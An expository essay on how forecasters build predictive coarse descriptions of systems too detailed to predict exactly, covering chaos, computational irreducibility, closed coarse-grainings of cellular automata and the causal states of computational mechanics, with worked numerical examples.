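# How agents form coarse abstractions of systems they cannot predict in detail

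## Fine and coarse descriptions, and why fine prediction fails

A coarse description of a system, such as the temperature of a gas, keeps a few facts about it and drops the rest. A litre of room air holds roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each of which collides with others billions of times a second. Nobody can predict where a given molecule will be one second from now, but anyone with a thermometer can predict that the air in a sealed, well-insulated flask will still be at 20 °C in an hour. Agents, meaning people, animals or machines that make forecasts and act on them, constantly face this difference in predictability because nearly every system they deal with has more detail than they can measure or compute. Physics, the philosophy of science and cognitive science each explain part of why some coarse descriptions work and how agents acquire theirs.

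### Microstates, partitions and coarse variables

A system's *microstate* is its complete description at the finest level considered, and its *dynamics* is the rule for how that state changes. For a traffic light that runs from green to amber to red and back to green, the microstate is the colour, and the dynamics is the rule that takes each colour to the next. For a gas in Newtonian mechanics, the microstate is a list of six numbers per molecule, three for position and three for velocity, and the dynamics consists of Newton's laws. Both systems are deterministic, meaning that each state has exactly one possible future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) calls this property unique evolution.

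A *coarse-graining* is a rule that groups microstates into classes and ignores the differences within each class. Mathematically, it is a partition, since every microstate falls into exactly one class. If cars may pass on green and on amber, the two classes, or *macrostates*, are green-or-amber and red. A *coarse variable* is a quantity whose value identifies the class the system is in, here "go" or "stop". Temperature is a coarse variable for a simple gas, and each temperature covers an immense number of arrangements of molecules with the same average energy of motion. The number of possible partitions grows quickly with the number of microstates, from five for three microstates to 115,975 for ten.

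Coarse-graining can make a deterministic system look random. Suppose a light repeats the sequence go, go, stop. An observer who sees only a single "go" cannot tell whether "go" or "stop" comes next, because they don't know where the light is in its fixed sequence.

A process is *Markov* if the probabilities for its next value depend only on its present value. The running total of heads in a series of coin flips is Markov, because the next total depends only on the present one and a fresh flip. The go/stop variable in the example is not Markov, because its next value also depends on the previous one; "stop, go" is followed by go, but "go, go" is followed by stop. In real systems it can be hard to know whether the chosen variables are enough to make the process Markov. Caprara and Vulpiani (2016), in *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics*, trace this problem to a 1953 paper by Onsager and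 Machlup and know of no general method for choosing the variables. A technique that Takens published in 1981 can reconstruct them from a series of measurements, but only if the investigator already knows that the system is deterministic, and it stops working once the motion occupies more than five or six dimensions.

### Uncertainty in bits

The *entropy* of a variable measures how uncertain its value is. In bits, it is

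H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible values and p is the probability of each. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit and two fair flips have 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

Now flip two fair coins, and let A be the result of the first and N the number of heads in both. N is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, which gives it an entropy of 1.5 bits. Anyone who learns A has two equally likely values of N left, so the *conditional entropy* H(N|A), the average uncertainty about N that remains once A is known, is 1 bit. The difference is the *mutual information*:

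I(A;N) = H(N) − H(N|A) = 0.5 bits.

Mutual information is symmetric, so N also gives half a bit about A. It is zero for independent variables, such as the two flips. A forecaster needs mutual information between what it can measure now and what matters to it later.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Determinism does not guarantee that mutual information. Caprara and Vulpiani distinguish determinism, which concerns how nature behaves, from predictability, which concerns what people can work out about it. Their simplest illustration is Bernoulli's shift, a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and discards the whole-number part. In binary, each step moves the point one place to the right and drops the digit now in front of it, so 0.1101… becomes 0.101…, then 0.01…. A forecaster who knows the starting number to twenty binary digits loses one digit per step, and after twenty steps knows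 nothing about where the number is between 0 and 1.

*Chaos* is dynamics of this kind, in which small differences between starting states grow exponentially. Write δ for the initial error and λ for the growth rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. After a time t the error is about δe^(λt). If the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast holds until δe^(λT) = Δ, and taking logarithms gives the *prediction horizon*:

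T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Halving the growth rate λ doubles the prediction horizon, because λ divides the whole expression. The measurement error δ is inside the logarithm, so halving it adds a fixed amount, (ln 2)/λ, however small the error already was. Where λ is negative, nearby trajectories converge and predictions improve with time, as *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (2025) points out.

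The growth of small errors can be calculated for billiard balls. A player shoots the first ball along a row of balls, each 5 cm across and placed one metre apart, with a tiny angular error δ. Over the distance L to the next ball, it drifts sideways by Lδ and strikes off-centre by that amount. The struck ball leaves along the line joining the two centres, which are one ball diameter, 2R, apart at contact, so the line is tilted by roughly Lδ/2R. Each collision therefore multiplies the angular error by about L/2R, which is 20. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ radian grows to 1 radian in ln(10¹⁰)/ln 20 ≈ 7.7 collisions, or about eight. The row fails slightly earlier, because after seven collisions the error is about 0.13 radian and the ball drifts 13 cm over the next metre, missing its neighbour. A player whose aim is a thousand times better gains ln(1000)/ln 20 ≈ 2.3, or two to three, more collisions.

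Pinball gives a similar result, though errors grow by a smaller factor. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disk, so an error the size of an atom reaches the size of the disks after 12 bounces.

The formula is an idealisation. *Predictability*, a survey of the subject, calls it "too naive" for any realistic system, because λ is a long-run average for infinitesimally small errors, whereas real errors are finite and their growth fluctuates. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the error is multiplied over five steps by 4, 3, ⅓, 4 and 2. It grows by an average factor of 2 per step, but shrinks on the third. Forecasters make use of this variation in error growth. Weather services run their models from many slightly different starting states and report the share of runs in which it rains. On these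 grounds, the encyclopedia calls it a myth that chaotic systems are unpredictable. They can be predicted for a while, and for longer from some states than from others.

Chaos requires a bounded range of states as well as exponentially growing error. If a forecaster miscounts a culture of a thousand bacteria by 1%, the forecast will be off by about ten thousand cells after ten doublings, but the error will still be 1% and the forecast will still be useful. The states of a billiard table or the atmosphere, by contrast, stay within a bounded range. The dynamics stretches small differences and folds the result back into that range, until the error is as large as the range.

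### Where the information goes

Newton's laws are reversible, so running them backwards from the exact final state would recover the exact initial state, and no information can be lost. How, then, does a forecaster who starts with precise knowledge eventually lose it all?

Bernoulli's shift can't be used to answer this question, because it discards a digit at each step. The baker's map is a reversible relative that keeps the digit. Its state consists of two numbers, x and y, written in binary, and each step moves the first digit of x to the front of the digits of y. Suppose the forecaster's instruments read the first ten digits of each number. After ten steps, the ten known digits of x have moved into y, and x begins with unmeasured digits. After twenty steps, y begins with unmeasured digits too. The forecaster still knows the same twenty digits of the state, but they now occupy places 11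 to 30 of y, which the instruments can't read. If the unmeasured digits behave like coin flips, a new reading at this point has 20 bits of entropy given the original one, and the mutual information between the two readings is zero.

In a gas or on a billiard table, the transfer is less simple because much of what the forecaster knows turns into correlations between digits it can read and digits it can't. Similarly, someone who learns only that two hidden coins show the same face has one bit of information about the pair but none about either coin on its own.

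The forecast that remains is a probability distribution, and it soon stops depending on what the forecaster measured. Caprara and Vulpiani ran Bernoulli's shift on 100,000 starting points scattered between 0.1 and 0.2, and on another 100,000 between 0.4 and 0.55. After a dozen or so steps, both sets had spread evenly over the whole interval from 0 to 1. The LessWrong essay *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* argues that in a chaotic gas, even large-scale predictions come to depend on lower and lower digits of the initial conditions, except for predictions of conserved quantities such as energy.

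Chaos would not prevent detailed prediction if a forecaster could measure the starting state exactly and calculate with enough digits. Faster computing would not remove the obstacle, because a computer cannot supply digits missing from the measurement.

### Limited measurement and outside noise

No measurement is perfect, and this limits prediction even without chaos. An error in a pendulum's measured starting angle persists without growing rapidly, so the forecast stays as imprecise as the measurement.

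Outside influences are harder to remove. Caprara and Vulpiani note that the standard pendulum equation omits air drag, friction at the pivot and the Earth's rotation. Galileo called such influences "accidents" and took great care to suppress them in his experiments. They act slowly on a pendulum, and a physicist can correct for some of them. In a chaotic system, each disturbance acts as a new initial error that grows exponentially. If a billiard player aimed perfectly but an air current deflected the first ball by 10⁻¹⁵ radian, that deflection alone would grow to one radian in about twelve collisions, by the formula above.

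So even a forecaster who measured the table perfectly could be wrong because of influences from outside it. The forecaster would also have to measure every outside body whose influence could reach the table in time to affect the outcome, and unlimited computing could not replace those measurements.

### Computational irreducibility

Even with every digit and a perfectly isolated system, the forecaster would still have to compute the answer before the system produces it. This is easy for an idealised planet, since a formula gives its position at any date without calculating the positions in between. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, argued that such shortcuts may be the exception. A process is *computationally irreducible* if no method finds its future state faster than running every step. Wolfram's argument starts from the fact that a computer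 is itself a physical system. A shortcut requires a more sophisticated computation than the one the system performs, and none exists if the system can act as a general-purpose computer.

The standard examples are cellular automata. Each is a row of black or white cells, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its neighbours. One such rule, Rule 30, can be stated in eight cases, yet Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, report that no one knows a way to compute an arbitrary cell of its pattern without running the system. The rule and the starting row are fully known, so the difficulty does not come from measurement. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, distinguishes irreducibility from chaos in the same way, since the computational work remains even with complete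 information.

It is less certain how much of the world is like this. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, treat Wolfram's claim that most systems are irreducible as a conjecture, and they find a flaw in the usual definition. Under that definition, a system is irreducible only if any forecaster must go through exactly the same states as the system. If an algorithm computed a slightly altered copy of every state and corrected the copy at the end, the system would not count as irreducible, even though the algorithm saved no work. A sensible definition also has to ignore the speed-up that is always available from building a machine that does several steps in one.

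Fredkin and Toffoli showed in 1982 that billiard balls bouncing off walls and one another can carry out any computation. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues infer in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) that predicting many colliding bodies is in general "inherently serial", meaning that a forecaster cannot save time by dividing the work among many processors. The inference rests on a widely held but unproven assumption in complexity theory, and it concerns the worst case. Liu and colleagues allow that an approximate answer, good enough for practical use, may take much less computation. Wolfram himself called the known constructions of computers out of gases "arcane", and nobody has shown that the air in an ordinary flask is performing a computation of this kind.

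Unlimited computing speed would remove this obstacle for any finite stretch of the future, because the forecaster could compute every step before the system reaches it. But for some systems, no computation of any length can settle questions about what they do in infinite time.

Each of the three obstacles limits some predictions about a system more than others. *Strong Chaos without Butterfly Effect in Dynamical Systems with Feedback* describes systems in which one part drives a second, chaotic part and is only weakly affected by it. The driving part can be predicted much further ahead than the rate at which errors grow in the whole system would suggest. Some cellular automata that seem irreducible cell by cell also become predictable when several cells are treated as one. The temperature in the flask is a more familiar example. The remaining questions are which coarse variables an agent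 can still predict when it cannot predict the microstate, and which of those it will adopt as its concepts.

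## When a coarse variable has dynamics of its own

An agent can forecast a coarse variable without tracking the microstate if the variable's present value fixes its next value, or at least the probabilities for its next value. Such a variable is *closed*. To test for closure, compare two calculations. In one, the system evolves for a step and the agent coarse-grains the result. In the other, the agent coarse-grains first and then applies a rule to the coarse value alone. The variable is closed if some rule makes the two calculations agree from every starting point. With f for the dynamics, C for the coarse-graining and g for the coarse rule, the condition is

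C(f(x)) = g(C(x)) for every microstate x.

Mathematicians call this a commuting condition, because the order of the two operations makes no difference. A suitable g exists exactly when any two microstates in the same class move to the same class.

British traffic lights cycle through red, red-and-amber, green and amber. The amber lamp is off at red and green and on in the phase after each, so the variable "amber on or off" alternates and is closed. The go/stop variable is not closed, because "go" can be followed by "go" or by "stop".

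Remembering the previous value fixes this failure, so in a wider sense a variable also counts as closed if its own past and present values are enough to forecast it. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction, groups such histories into "causal states". Rosas and colleagues arranged several kinds of closure in a hierarchy.

### Lumping the states of a Markov chain

For a system that moves at random, the condition applies to probabilities. Kemeny and Snell, in their textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960), called a chain *lumpable* if all the states in a class have the same total probability of moving to each class. If p_ij is the probability of moving from state i to state j, then for every pair of classes A and B,

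Σ p_ij, summed over the states j in B, is the same for every i in A.

Here is a chain with four states:

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The states can be grouped as {1,2} and {3,4}. From state 1 the probability of staying in {1,2} is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, and from state 2 it is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. States 3 and 4 both stay in {3,4} with probability 0.7. The partition is therefore closed, and the coarse variable is itself a two-state Markov chain. If it starts in {1,2}, the probability that it is there t steps later is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5ᵗ, or 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65 for the first three steps. An agent can calculate these numbers without knowing whether the chain started in state 1 or state 2.

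The states could instead be grouped as {1,3} and {2,4}. The chain stays in {1,3} with probability 0.2 from state 1 and 0.6 from state 3, so an agent who knows only that the chain is in {1,3} doesn't know which probability applies. It could use the long-run average, which is 0.38 because the chain is in state 1 slightly more often than in state 3. But that figure would mislead anyone who had just put the chain in state 1.

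One can always merge states and add up their probabilities, whether or not the result is closed. In *Coarse-graining dynamics to maximize irreversibility*, Yu, Leighton and Lynn (2025) choose the mergers that best preserve the difference between the process and the same process run backwards, which is a different goal from closure. An agent that acts on the chain needs more than lumpability, because its coarse variable must also determine what its actions do and what rewards they bring.

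### Cellular automata in blocks

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld searched systematically for closed variables in the 256 elementary cellular automata, first in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and at greater length in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). In an elementary automaton, a cell's neighbourhood is the cell itself and the one on each side. There are eight possible neighbourhoods and two possible outcomes for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

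Their procedure first divides the row into blocks of N cells. The investigator runs the rule for N steps on every possible arrangement of three adjacent blocks and records what the middle block becomes. This produces a new automaton whose cells are blocks, with 2ᴺ possible colours, and so far no information has been lost. The investigator then chooses a *projection*, which assigns each kind of block one of a smaller set of colours. If triples with the same three projected colours always produce middle blocks with the same projected colour, the commuting condition holds and the investigator can read off the coarse rule, each step of which corresponds to N steps of the original. Otherwise, the investigator tries another projection.

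Israeli and Goldenfeld's main example is rule 146, which makes a cell black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if one neighbour was the only black cell of the three. Its patterns look random. They grouped the cells into blocks of three and coloured a block black only if all three of its cells were black. The blocks follow rule 128, under which a block is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. Black regions therefore shrink steadily from both ends until they vanish.

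Under rule 146, three adjacent black cells can arise only from five adjacent black cells, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. So however disordered the rest of the pattern is, a block is entirely black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were entirely black before, which is rule 128.

Rule 184 is a toy model of single-lane traffic in which a black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of two and found that the number of cars in each block (zero, one or two) is a closed variable. In the coarse picture, white regions are empty road, grey regions are mostly free-flowing traffic, and black regions are traffic jams.

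They found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules, including rules from all four of Wolfram's classes, which group cellular automata by how complex their patterns look. They failed on rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and on the versions of each with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. Zenil and colleagues reported that no one knows a shortcut for rule 30.

### Irrelevant and relevant detail

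A projection that satisfies the commuting condition can lose information in two ways. One is to discard details that Israeli and Goldenfeld call *irrelevant*, meaning that the microscopic future soon stops depending on them. Under rule 146, for example, two pairs of the 64 possible six-cell blocks are interchangeable, because replacing a block with its partner makes a difference that disappears within a few steps. Merging each pair gives a coarse automaton with 62 colours that is as complex as the original and reproduces all of its long-run behaviour.

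A detail is *relevant* if changing it changes the microscopic future. The reduction of rule 146 to rule 128 discards relevant detail because it does not distinguish among the seven kinds of block that contain a white cell. Replacing one of these blocks with another can cause changes that spread through the row without limit, but it never affects which blocks are entirely black. Israeli and Goldenfeld compare this to a chaotic system with two separate regions of motion. A coarse variable can record which region the system is in without tracking its unpredictable path within that region.

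Grouping states 1 and 2 of the four-state chain also discards relevant detail. State 1 sometimes moves to state 4 and state 2 never does, but the probability of leaving {1,2} is the same from both. A complicated system can be made simple only by discarding relevant detail, and the agent has some choice about which relevant detail to discard. According to Israeli and Goldenfeld, the system determines which projections are valid, and observers choose among those based on their interests.

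### What the 240 successes amount to

A variable that always has the same value is closed, since its next value is never in doubt. But it is useless to an agent, because its entropy is zero and it therefore has no mutual information with anything the agent might want to forecast. Israeli and Goldenfeld excluded projections that give every block the same colour, but they allowed some that come very close to doing so.

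Rule 110 is the only elementary cellular automaton rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld count as proven irreducible, because it can carry out any computation. One coarse-graining of it colours each block of five cells black if the block is 01010, where 1 is black, and white otherwise. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so that block can appear only in the starting row, and after one coarse step the whole coarse row is white for ever. The coarse variable therefore follows rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that this coarse-graining is trivial.

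Their other coarse-grainings of rule 110 discard only irrelevant detail. With blocks of six cells, the number of colours falls from 64 to 63. With blocks of twelve, it falls from 4,096 to 2,965, but specifying a colour still takes 11.5 bits instead of 12. The resulting automaton can do all the computations that rule 110 can, so it is just as irreducible. Avoiding unreachable blocks also shrinks the lookup table, to about 3% of its full size for blocks of 21. This saves a constant factor at each block size, but the system remains irreducible.

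The trick with rule 0 works for most elementary rules. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, point out that a rule reduces to rule 0 exactly when there is a block it never produces. A rule that can produce every block is *surjective*, meaning that every row has a possible predecessor. *Classification of two-dimensional binary cellular automata with respect to surjectivity* (2012) lists twelve surjective elementary rules, counting mirror images and colour swaps as one, and these represent 30 of the 256. Each of the other 226 has some block it never produces, so it can be coarse-grained to rule 0.

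Of the 30 surjective rules, 14 either copy a cell or record whether the number of black cells among two or three is odd, in some cases with the colours reversed. Grouping cells into blocks preserves this simple arithmetic, and Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained all 14. The other 16 are the rules they failed to coarse-grain. The total of 240 would therefore have been the same even if the 226 non-surjective rules could be coarse-grained only to rule 0. Many of them, including rules 146 and 184, have better coarse-grainings, but the total doesn't show how many.

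*Cultivating the Garden of Eden* (2022) explains a theorem of Moore and Myhill that a cellular automaton has unreachable patterns exactly when it has "twins", different patterns that can replace each other without changing the next state. The difference between twins is irrelevant detail. The 16 failures have no unreachable patterns, so they have no irrelevant detail to discard at any block size. Any coarse-graining of them must therefore discard relevant detail.

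Even the reduction of rule 146 to rule 128 describes very little of what usually happens. In a random starting row, one in eight blocks of three cells is entirely black. After one coarse step, only one block in 512 is, because nine cells in the starting row must have been black, and after two steps it is one in 32,768. The coarse row soon turns white while rule 146 continues to produce its irregular pattern in the original cells. Weeks, Polack and Stepney, in *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata* (2008), observed that exact coarse-grainings often predict a rule's early behaviour correctly and then die out in this way.

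Better examples exist, although Israeli and Goldenfeld had to construct them. One is an automaton in which each cell carries a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. Ignoring the letters leaves a predictable variable, but only because the letters never affect the digits. Another is based on a 14-colour automaton by Albert and Culik that can carry out any computation. Albert and Culik had left part of the rule open. Israeli and Goldenfeld completed it so that cells otherwise keep their colour, and found a four-colour coarse automaton whose state never changes. It represents three kinds of persistent structure and omits the activity around them. These examples show that an irreducible system can have a predictable and informative coarse variable.

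Predicting a coarse variable is different from predicting the system in detail. Someone who wants to know where rule 110's moving structures will collide still has to run it, and philosophers call patterns that can only be found this way weakly emergent. Two later works make stronger claims for coarse variables. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) reports that rule 110 became "a much simpler predictable system" without saying how little that system describes. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) argues from the gas laws that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects a failure to identify the right variables.

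If a coarse-graining satisfies the commuting condition, a finite check of every triple of blocks guarantees that its predictions will hold from any starting row for any number of steps. Zenil and colleagues are therefore too sceptical when they object that nobody can know whether coarse predictions will keep working without trying every case. Their objection does apply to a regularity that an observer has merely noticed.

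### Searching for closed variables

The hard part is finding a projection to check. For blocks of N cells, there are 2 to the power 2ᴺ ways to colour the blocks black and white. For N = 7 that is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and Song and Grochow estimate that trying them all, at a thousandth of a second each, would take about 10²⁷ years. Their algorithm colours the blocks one at a time and abandons a partial colouring as soon as it breaks the commuting condition, so they could search every elementary rule up to N = 7 on a laptop. They found 56 coarse-grainings that were missing from Israeli and Goldenfeld's map, which stopped at N = 4. Of these, 32 lead to rule 0 or its all-black counterpart, rule 255. They found none for the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld had failed to coarse-grain, and whether any exists remains open.

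Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that coarse-graining would eventually succeed with larger blocks. The lookup table for blocks of N cells has 2³ᴺ entries, but the original rule's eight entries determine all of them. The table must therefore be highly regular, which should make it easier to group blocks consistently. They found two-colour coarse-grainings for about a third of the elementary rules using blocks of two cells, compared with one in about 16 million randomly chosen four-colour automata. When they generated automata with increasingly regular tables, the success rate approached 100%.

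Unreachable blocks again account for some of this. To exclude them, Israeli and Goldenfeld repeated the test with projections that divide the colours equally between black and white, and the trend persisted. But an equal division does not entirely exclude the trivial case, because when at least half of the colours are unreachable, all the colours assigned to black or all those assigned to white can be ones that never appear. The trend is therefore weak evidence about the 16 surjective rules, where this cannot happen.

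*From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses the term *algorithmic emergence* for the discovery of a short coarse law that nobody could have derived from the microscopic rules. It gives two reasons why such laws cannot always be found. The first is that there may be none. For example, an automaton can simulate a computer reading a tape, with the symbol currently under the reading head as the coarse variable. With a suitable starting state, the variable's history can be any string of symbols. Most strings have no description appreciably shorter than themselves, so knowing the automaton's rule exactly does not help to summarise them.

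The second reason is that no algorithm can always find the shortest description, even where a short one exists. Such an algorithm would compute a string's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints it, and mathematicians have proved that no program can do this for every string.

Both results concern guarantees. Almost nobody would choose the variable in the tape example to summarise the system, and the example doesn't show how often good variables exist in nature. The preprint lists thermodynamics and fluid dynamics among the exceptions, and attributes them to symmetries and to the averaging of many weakly related parts. An agent also doesn't need the shortest possible description. For a given block size, a finite search will determine whether a closed variable exists, so the practical obstacles are the computation the search requires and not knowing at what block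 size to stop.

### Closed variables can be chaotic

An agent can ignore the microstate when a coarse variable is closed, but may still be unable to forecast that variable far ahead. In the baker's map, the next value of x depends only on x, so x is a closed coarse variable of the pair (x, y). But x follows the Bernoulli shift, which is chaotic.

In fluid dynamics, for example, we can calculate how the density, velocity and temperature at each point of a fluid will change from the present values of those quantities, without reference to individual molecules. Flows can still be turbulent, and small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow until a detailed weather forecast is useless after a couple of weeks. The coarse variables are therefore chaotic too, but they can be predicted much further ahead than the motion of the molecules.

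Israeli and Goldenfeld call a system "compactable" if it has a coarse-graining at all, and "predictable" only if the system or one of its coarse-grainings is computationally reducible. The 63-colour version of rule 110 is closed but irreducible.

### Approximate closure

Outside mathematics, closure is rarely exact. The equations of fluid dynamics apply when the fluid's properties change little over the distance a molecule travels between collisions, which is about 70 nanometres in ordinary air. How well one temperature reading in a flask predicts the next depends on the flask's insulation. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) proposes a common mathematical framework for theories of emergence in which the relation between levels can be strict or approximate.

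How much an imperfection matters depends on what the coarse dynamics does with errors. Suppose that ignoring the microstate adds an error of at most ε at each step, and that the coarse rule multiplies any error already present by at most r. The error e after each step then satisfies

e_(t+1) ≤ ε + r e_t, and so e_t ≤ ε(1 + r + r² + … + r^(t−1)).

If r is below 1, old errors fade as new ones arrive, and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − r). In the four-state chain, the coarse rule halves any error in the probability of being in {1,2}, so r is 0.5. Suppose the chain stayed in {1,2} with probability 0.81 from state 1 and 0.79 from state 2. An agent that used 0.8 for both would add an error of at most 0.01 per step, and its forecast would be off by at most 0.02, however far ahead it looked.

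Suppose each step multiplies existing errors by at most r. If r is 1, the errors add up. A flask that loses at most 0.1 °C an hour will be within 1 °C of its starting temperature after ten hours. If r is above 1, as in a chaotic system, each small error introduced by the microstate can grow exponentially. With r = 2 and a new error of one part in a million at each step, the bound on the total error exceeds a tenth after 17 steps.

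These are worst cases, and a partition that fails the exact condition badly may still do well on the states a system usually visits. With the grouping {1,3} and {2,4}, for example, the probability of staying in {1,3} is 0.2 from one state and 0.6 from the other. But once the chain has run for a long time, the average is 0.38, and remembering the previous class would change that only to 0.40 or 0.37, so an agent that uses the average loses little.

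Weeks and colleagues looked for coarse automata of this approximate kind. They tested only the arrangements of blocks found in a short starting row, rather than every arrangement as Israeli and Goldenfeld had, and accepted coarse rules that would sometimes be wrong. They then ran the original and the coarse automaton side by side and measured the mutual information between them. For rule 162 with blocks of two, the exact coarse-graining is rule 128, which shared 0.28 bits with the original after four coarse steps and 0.09 after ten, as its pattern died out. An approximate coarse-graining to rule 170 shared 1.88 bits after four steps and 1.83 after ten, so its mistakes hardly accumulated.

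An agent faces the same choice with rule 186. Its exact coarse-graining, again to rule 128, follows triangular shapes that soon disappear. An approximate coarse-graining to rule 170 makes errors but captures the diagonal stripes that persist. *Frequency-Histogram Coarse Graining in Elementary Cellular Automata and 2D CA* (2025) applies a different approximation, based on frequency counts, to all the elementary rules and to Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton. Earlier, on selected elementary rules, the method had roughly located the boundaries between regions of regular pattern. These boundaries move and collide like particles.

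## The smallest summary that still predicts

Testing the commuting condition requires the microscopic rule, which Israeli and Goldenfeld had because they were studying automata they could run. Most agents have only a record of coarse observations, such as a series of thermometer readings, and must work out from that record what is worth remembering. To predict the traffic light that repeats go, go, stop, an agent needs to remember only whether the record ends in "stop", in "stop, go" or in "go, go".

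### Causal states

A *causal state* is a class of histories that all give the same probabilities for the future. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if

P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future.

Despite the name, the definition uses only probabilities. According to *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems* (Crutchfield, James and colleagues, 2014), a 1989 paper by Crutchfield and Young first posed the problem of finding the smallest fully predictive model and solved it this way. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) later proved in *Computational Mechanics* that the solution is unique.

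Every forecasting method treats some histories as equivalent. A method that uses only the last five readings, for instance, groups together all histories that end in the same five. Methods can therefore be compared by how they group histories. Grouping them by causal state loses no predictive information, because someone who knows only the causal state makes the same forecast as someone who knows the whole history.

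Suppose instead that a grouping puts together two histories with different forecasts, one with a 0.9 probability of rain and the other with 0.3. Anyone who knows only the class must use an average of the two, which is wrong for both, so the class has less mutual information with the future than the histories had. A grouping that loses no predictive information therefore can't mix histories from different causal states. It can split a causal state into smaller classes, but those extra distinctions never change a forecast. Apart from exceptions among histories of probability zero, the causal states are the coarsest grouping that loses no predictive information.

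The observer can use the causal states without storing the record of past observations. Two histories in the same causal state give the same probabilities for every future, and they still do after the same new observation extends both. The present causal state and the new observation therefore determine the next causal state, and the sequence of causal states is Markov even when the observations are not. The causal states and their transition probabilities form the process's *ε-machine*. Agents with different stakes can use the same states, since *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* reports that they are enough for optimal prediction under any reasonable way of scoring errors.

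An observer with no record of the process's past first has to find out which causal state it is in. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026), which applies the theory to one-dimensional chains of magnetic spins, represents this stage with additional "transient" states. For the traffic light, a first observation of "stop" identifies the causal state, but a first observation of "go" leaves two possibilities.

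### A process with two causal states

The golden mean process prints 0s and 1s. After a 0 it always prints 1, and after a 1 it prints either symbol with equal probability. It gets its name because there are 2, 3, 5 and 8 possible sequences of one, two, three and four symbols, and the ratio between successive numbers approaches the golden mean.

All histories that end in 0 give the same forecast, and so do all histories that end in 1, so there are two causal states. Let p be the long-run share of 1s. Every 0 follows a 1, and half of the 1s have a 0 after them, so the share of 0s is p/2. The shares add up to 1, so p = 2/3. The causal state for histories ending in 1 therefore has probability 2/3, and the one for histories ending in 0 has probability 1/3.

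Three quantities describe the process:

| Quantity | What it measures | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical complexity | Entropy of the causal state, which is the memory that optimal forecasting needs | −⅔ log₂ ⅔ − ⅓ log₂ ⅓ | 0.918 |
| Entropy rate | Uncertainty about the next symbol, given the whole past | ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 | 0.667 |
| Predictive information | Mutual information between the past and the future | 0.918 − 0.667 | 0.252 |

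The last calculation starts from the entropy of a symbol seen without context, which is also 0.918 bits. Knowing the past reduces this to 0.667 bits. Because the process is Markov, the forecast of the next symbol already contains all the information the past provides about the future. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) gives the exact values as log₂3 − 2/3 for the complexity and log₂3 − 4/3 for the predictive information.

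The observer must therefore store 0.918 bits to gain 0.252 bits about the future. The rest of the memory stores a distinction that often turns out not to matter, because if the next symbol is 1, it could have come from either causal state, and what happens afterwards no longer depends on which.

Storing more of the past would not improve prediction. An observer who kept the last two symbols would distinguish 11, 01 and 10, each with probability 1/3. That takes 1.585 bits of memory and still yields 0.252 bits of information about the future. *Inferring Pattern and Disorder in Close-Packed Structures from X-ray Diffraction Studies* merges the two histories that end in 1 for this reason.

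Every history of a fair coin gives the same forecast, so there is one causal state. The statistical complexity and the predictive information are both zero, although the entropy rate is 1 bit. A source that strictly alternates between 0 and 1 has an entropy rate of zero, but its complexity and predictive information are both 1 bit. Statistical complexity therefore differs from Kolmogorov complexity, which is highest for random strings. Shalizi and Crutchfield treat structure and randomness as separate properties, and a process can have a little or a lot of either.

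### How far macrostates depend on the observer

In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore apply causal states to an old dispute in physics about whether macrostates and entropy merely reflect what an observer doesn't know about the molecules, or whether macrostates depend purely on how the system behaves. Shalizi and Moore object that, on the first view, an ice cube would melt because somebody became sufficiently ignorant of it. The second view implies that there should be a single correct set of macrostates, but physicists successfully describe the same fluid both by its overall temperature and volume and by the density and velocity at each point.

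Shalizi and Moore accept part of each view. The observer chooses which quantities to measure and forecast, according to their instruments and interests. If the present values don't give the best possible forecast, the observer adds past values or measures something else until the resulting states are Markov. The coarsest set of states at which this process can stop is unique. It consists of the causal states of the original observations, which the system's dynamics alone determine.

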